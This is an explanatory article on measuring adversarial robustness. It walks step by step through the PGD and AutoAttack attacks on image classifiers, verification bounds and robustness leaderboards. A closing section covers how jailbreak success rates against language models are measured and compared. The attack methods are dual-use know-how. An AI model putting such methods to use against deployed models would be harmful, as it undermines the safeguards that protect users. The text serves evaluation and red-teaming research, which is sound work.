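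An attack result means little without its threat model, which states the attacker's goal, their access to the model and the changes they may make. The goal can be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), such as reading a stop sign as a priority sign. Access can be white-box or black-box, as for test generators. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) allows any change that gives a valid image within a distance ε of the seed. For CIFAR-10 photographs, ε is usually an L-infinity distance of 8/255, so each colour value may change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

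The main score is robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = images classified correctly under every permitted change ÷ all images

If a model misclassifies 10 of 100 images before any perturbation and an attack makes it misclassify 40 of the other 90, its robust accuracy is at most 50 percent. It could be lower, because the attack may have missed some failures.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a popular white-box attack. Despite its name, it moves uphill, towards a higher loss. With an L-infinity limit, it works like this:

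1. Start from the seed, or from a random image within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, which indicates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise it.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has gone past the limit, or past black or white, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and report a failure if the model gives a wrong answer.

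Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.50, the limit on changes is 0.03 and each step is 0.02. If brightening the pixel raises the loss, it moves to 0.52 and then to 0.54, which the projection reduces to 0.53. It stays there unless the gradient changes direction. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes only one step.

PGD can miss failures. Croce and Hein found that its results depend heavily on the step size, and that the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so running the attack longer does not necessarily make it stronger.

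When a model is very confident, the usual loss is so close to zero that the computer rounds its gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. This happened with a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant made PGD work much better without changing any of the model's answers.

### AutoAttack

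Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to work without tuning for each new model. It starts with Auto-PGD, an improved version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The step size starts at twice the permitted distance. At set checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves it if fewer than 75 percent of recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, and then continues from the best image so far.

They also wrote a loss that does not depend on how confident the model is:

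loss = −(score for the right class − highest score for a wrong class) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

If the right class scores 10 and the next two classes score 7 and 4, the loss is −(10 − 7) ÷ (10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 makes the model far more confident but leaves the loss at −0.5.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on every image:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
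- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that makes the model fail.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that searches at random, with up to 5,000 model runs per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The table gives the percentage of images that each of five models still classified correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack. It names each model after the first author of the paper that introduced it. The last column is the robust accuracy that the original paper reported.

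| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
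| Zhang, MNIST | 98.38 | 95.32 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 | 93.96 | 96.38 |

Two attacks broke Pang's model on every image, but the model would look extremely robust if tested only with the usual loss. FAB found no failures in Xiao's model, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found more than any of the white-box attacks. The attacks succeeded on different images, so the accuracy of Xiao's model against all of them combined is lower than its accuracy against any single attack.

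Many of the defences that Croce and Hein retested had looked strong only because the original attack was weak. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models that always give the same answer to the same image, and it lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original result, which had required 180 restarts of PGD.

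### Upper and lower bounds

If an attack changes an image and the model misclassifies it, the model has a weakness, provided the original label is still correct. Anyone can confirm the error by running the model on that image. When an attack finds no such image, another attack still might, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which is the model's accuracy in the worst case.

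Verification gives a lower bound on the share of images on which a model is robust. A verifier calculates limits on the model's outputs for all permitted changes to an image together, rather than trying the changes one at a time. It counts the image as robust if no output within those limits would change the answer.

A verifier can fail to prove something that is true. Suppose a pixel x may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the score for the right class is x, and the score for the only other class is x − 0.1. The right class always leads by 0.1. But a simple verifier that calculates each range separately gets 0.4 to 0.6 for the right class and 0.3 to 0.5 for the other. The ranges overlap, so the verifier cannot rule out a wrong answer. Together, the two methods give:

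verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Zhang's MNIST model has a robust accuracy of at least 93.32 percent, as verified by its developers. AutoAttack lowered the upper bound from 96.38 to 93.96 percent. Among MNIST's 10,000 test images, that reduces the number whose robustness is neither proven nor disproven from about 306 to 64.

Bounds this close are hard to get for larger models. Calculating robust accuracy exactly requires solving an NP-hard problem for each image, so no known method is fast for all networks. In 2020, models with proofs were not yet competitive with other defences on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large. A proof also covers only the changes in its threat model, so the bounds for Zhang's model apply to pixel changes of up to 0.3 but not to rotated digits.

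### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard attack. Developers may learn to beat this attack without making their models more robust, so the organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for one specific defence. They want to show the best known estimate of each model's robustness, but most entries have no proof of robustness.

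*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 models on the leaderboard. The last column compares their accuracy on unchanged images with that of ordinary networks, using only the models that had an available figure for exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset and limit | Models | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy, under attack | Accuracy lost on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
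| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The best model in the first row classifies 93.6 percent of unchanged images correctly and 75.28 percent under attack. In 2020, the highest accuracy under attack that Croce and Hein found with the same limit was 59.53 percent. That is substantial progress, but changes that people would barely notice still make the best model misclassify another 18 percent of images. The newest models in this row date from 2024, so either no later model has beaten them or researchers have lost interest in the leaderboard.

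The choice of attack still matters for these models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for RobustBench models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images under 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. The ranking also changed: a WideResNet was ahead of a small XCiT network under PGD, with 48.4 percent accuracy against 46.0, but behind it under AutoAttack, with 42.4 percent against 43.1. The 0.7-point difference under AutoAttack is only seven images, so the two models are best regarded as equal, which PGD alone would not have shown.

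### How often failures occur

Random testing estimates how often a model fails when changes to its input come from a stated distribution, such as Gaussian noise of a certain strength. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the model still answers correctly after such a change.

A random test can support a useful conclusion even if it finds no failures. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 independent trials and the model passes them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that to 5 percent gives the upper limit:

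p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a model passes all 1,000 trials, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.3 percent. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 10,000 passes without a failure would give 0.03 percent.

Passed tests put a valid statistical limit on a model's failure rate only if the trials are independent. Ten noisy versions of each of 100 photographs are not 1,000 independent trials of how the model handles new photographs, because versions of an easy photograph tend to pass together. The limit also applies only to the distribution tested, so a thousand passes in light noise put no limit on the failure rate in fog.

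This formula does not apply to failures from a guided search. Suppose one in 100,000 random changes to a digit makes a classifier fail. A test of 1,000 random changes would find no failure 99 percent of the time, yet PGD might find one for 90 of 100 seeds. These results are consistent because 90 percent is the share of seeds with a failure that PGD could find within the permitted distance, while 0.001 percent is the chance that a random change causes a failure.

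The failure rate from fuzzing or evolutionary search also doesn't show how often a model would fail on real inputs, because these methods build new inputs from ones that came close to failing or triggered new behavior. If 20 percent of the generated inputs fail, there is no reason to expect the same rate on real ones. To estimate the real rate, the tester would have to weight each result to correct for how much more likely the search was than random sampling to choose that input. This is difficult when the search keeps adjusting its choices based on earlier results.

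### From random noise to the nearest failure

Frequency and distance are nevertheless related. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues start with a model whose decision boundary is flat, so that all the errors lie on the far side of a plane. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the L2 distance from an image to its nearest error is then:

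distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1 percent it is −2.33, so when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the nearest error is 0.233 away.

The noise is much larger than that. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and noise that changes each by about 0.1 has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. An attack needs a change only about one twenty-fourth as large, because it can put the whole change into the one direction that leads straight to the boundary, while random noise spreads over all 3,072 directions.

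This also limits how much random testing can reveal about attacks. If a model passes 1,000 trials with this noise, its error rate is probably no higher than 0.3 percent, and a flat boundary would be at least 0.27 away. A million passes would raise that distance only to about 0.45, less than a tenth of the noise's typical length.

The formula worked well for several neural network classifiers, even though their boundaries are not flat. For each image, Ford and colleagues found the noise strength that caused errors 1 percent of the time and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the prediction. The model that deviated most had been trained on images from an attack (adversarial training), and its errors were further away than predicted. PGD may have missed closer errors, so the measured distances are upper limits.

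The formula is less reliable for individual images. In one case, a model mistook 0.1 percent of the noisy versions of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

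A related result holds for boundaries of any shape. If at least 1 percent of an image's noisy versions are errors, again with σ = 0.1, then at least half of all its noisy versions lie within 0.233 of an error. A flat boundary makes this distance largest. The theorem does not prove that the original image is close to an error, because it covers only the noisy versions.

Ford and colleagues suggest using noise as a quick check on defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had appeared to work because they disrupted the attack's gradients. None improved accuracy in noise, which would have been a warning. The check is not conclusive, however, because they also found an MNIST model that was more robust to small attacks but no better in noise.

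### Do test generators find more varied failures than attacks?

Supporters of test generators often argue that attacks keep exploiting the same weakness while testing explores the model more widely. In their paper on the coverage criterion NPC, Xie and colleagues describe the goal of testing as triggering diverse decision logic to detect more errors. That aim is reasonable, but showing that generators achieve it requires a direct comparison with attacks.

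Comparing test generators with adversarial attacks requires equal seeds, limits and budgets. It also requires grouping the real failures into faults, because very few faults can produce a high failure count.

The evaluation of CAGFuzz, the coverage-guided tool that makes its variants with an image-generating network, includes an attack. Zhang and colleagues used four methods to make 2,000 changed images per dataset, all from images that the models had classified correctly:

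| Errors found by | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGFuzz | 894 | 284 | 720 | 1,898 |
| DeepHunter | 670 | 193 | 456 | 1,319 |
| FGSM (attack) | 162 | 69 | 278 | 509 |
| DeepXplore | 34 | 20 | 18 | 72 |

CAGFuzz found 3.7 times as many errors as FGSM, but DeepXplore, another test generator, found only a seventh as many as FGSM. This comparison is a weak test of attacks, because FGSM takes a single step and PGD or AutoAttack would normally find more errors. CAGFuzz also limits changes by comparing features, while FGSM limits the change to each pixel. The DeepHunter row comes from a partial reimplementation that used only its eight image transformations. The table counts errors but doesn't show how varied they were.

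Mzoughi and colleagues rated AdvGAN's perturbations as less diverse than those of DeepHunter and Sinvad. However, they did not hold the three tools to the same limits, and they measured diversity only by how much the perturbations varied in size.

The best evidence for the claim is indirect. Yang and colleagues found that retraining a model on failures from gradient-based methods did not fix the failures from coverage-driven ones. The two kinds of method therefore expose different weaknesses, but this does not show which finds more.

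Much of the difference between the failures found by test generators and by adversarial attacks may come from the changes each permits rather than how each searches. DeepHunter can rotate an image, which PGD with a limit of 8/255 cannot do. Under the same limit, DeepHunter would lose its rotations and much of its variety. An attack that was allowed to rotate images could search for the worst angle. A tester who wants varied failures should probably allow more kinds of change before choosing a search method.

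Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, combine attacks and testing by using attacks to produce the inputs and a separate method to decide which to run first. They train a copy of the tested model from its answers and make many slightly damaged versions of that copy. They first run the inputs that change the answers of many damaged versions, because these inputs are probably close to a decision boundary. The method needs no access to the tested model's internals, and it uncovered failures faster than the methods they compared it with.

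### Does retraining on failures carry over?

Training a classifier on one kind of changed image reliably improves its accuracy on that kind. In *Testing Deep Learning Models*, Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) rotated handwritten digits with a setting of 90 degrees, which lowered a classifier's accuracy from 99.26 to 57.04 percent. After training on rotated digits, it scored 98.45 percent on rotated digits and 98.72 percent on ordinary ones. But training on extremely zoomed digits reduced accuracy on ordinary digits to 17.21 percent, so it is safer to add changed images to the original training data than to replace that data with them. Ahuja and colleagues did not test whether either classifier resisted adversarial attacks better.

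Other studies suggest that random changes are poor preparation for attacks. On CIFAR-100, the PRBench results by Zhang and colleagues include one network trained with random changes and another trained on PGD images:

| Training | Accuracy, no change | Accuracy under attack | Robustness score, mildest random changes | Robustness score, strongest random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 79.0% | Under 1% | 97.3% | 53.6% |
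| PGD images | 61.1% | 24.2 to 28.2% | 99.2% | 89.6% |

The robustness scores measure how well a network keeps its original answers when inputs are perturbed, so they can be far higher than its accuracy. Under mild random changes, the first network looks almost as robust as the second, but hardly any of its correct answers stay correct under attack.

Ford and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise moderately improved models' resistance to adversarial attacks, though less than adversarial training did.

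Training for robustness can also lower accuracy on natural changes that are very different from the training images, and an average over many corruptions can hide these losses. On the corruption benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved a CIFAR-10 model's overall score, with especially large gains on blur. In the most severe contrast test, however, its accuracy was 55.3 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for an ordinary model. Training with noise had a similar effect on ImageNet, where average accuracy rose from 45.0 to 52.6 percent but accuracy in fog fell from 60.0 to 54.0 percent.

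There is only weak evidence that images from test generators are better for retraining than images from attacks. When Zhang and colleagues retrained LeNet-1 on a small set of digits, its accuracy was 72.6 percent with CAGFuzz images and 70.6 percent with FGSM images. They tested on only 40 images, four per digit, so the difference is less than one image, although they averaged over five training runs. They also did not measure the model's resistance to attacks.

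The reported gain for VGG-19 was much larger. After retraining, its accuracy on a mixture of ordinary test images and CAGFuzz images rose from 75.86 to 95.96 percent. The error count used seeds from the test set. If the retraining used the same seeds, the model had trained on near-copies of its test images, which would explain a large part of the gain.

### When attack success rates are comparable

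An attacker of a language model tries to make it comply with a request that it should refuse. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which here generally means the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. This rate is closer to a seed failure rate than to an input failure rate, and it rises with the number of attempts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish two uses of adversarial attacks. One is to show that an attack can succeed, which requires only one success, not a rate. The other is to compare the success rates of different methods, which requires measuring the same quantity accurately for each.

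In one example, a published study reported a success rate of 89 percent for its new method and 31 percent for an older one, but it gave the new method 392 attempts per request and the older one a single final attempt. If a model complied with a request only 1 percent of the time, at least one of 392 attempts would succeed with a probability of 98 percent (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The two success rates therefore cannot show which method is more effective.

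A fair comparison also needs a control that sends unchanged requests the same number of times. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unchanged requests to the older model Llama 2 7B 50 times each, 83 percent succeeded at least once. The best attack in an earlier study of that model had scored 88 percent with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap is approximate, but most of the attack's apparent success may have come from repetition.

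Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much such choices matter on three small open models. One method led another by 32 percentage points when it could produce up to 25 responses per request and the other could produce only one. When both could produce five, the first method trailed by 50 points. The researchers also changed how the first method organised its search, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

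The choice of judge had an even larger effect. For one type of attack, the average success rate was 96.0 percent when any response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7 percent when a language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected responses only restated the request in English, without refusing or answering it.

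Testing a request repeatedly gives the judge more chances to report a false success. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 once, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, the language-model judge counted half of the requests as successes, though some of these could be mistakes. A judge that wrongly accepts 1 percent of harmless responses will report at least one false success in 100 of them 63 percent of the time.

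Test requests need checking, as changed images do, because a model that answers a harmless request has not failed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests from a widely used set that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. Only one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were harmless.

Even a judge with the same overall accuracy on two models can make one look safer. Suppose attacks really succeed half the time on both, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each:

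| | Successes the judge catches | Failed attacks the judge counts as successes | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Model B appears much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its responses. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.
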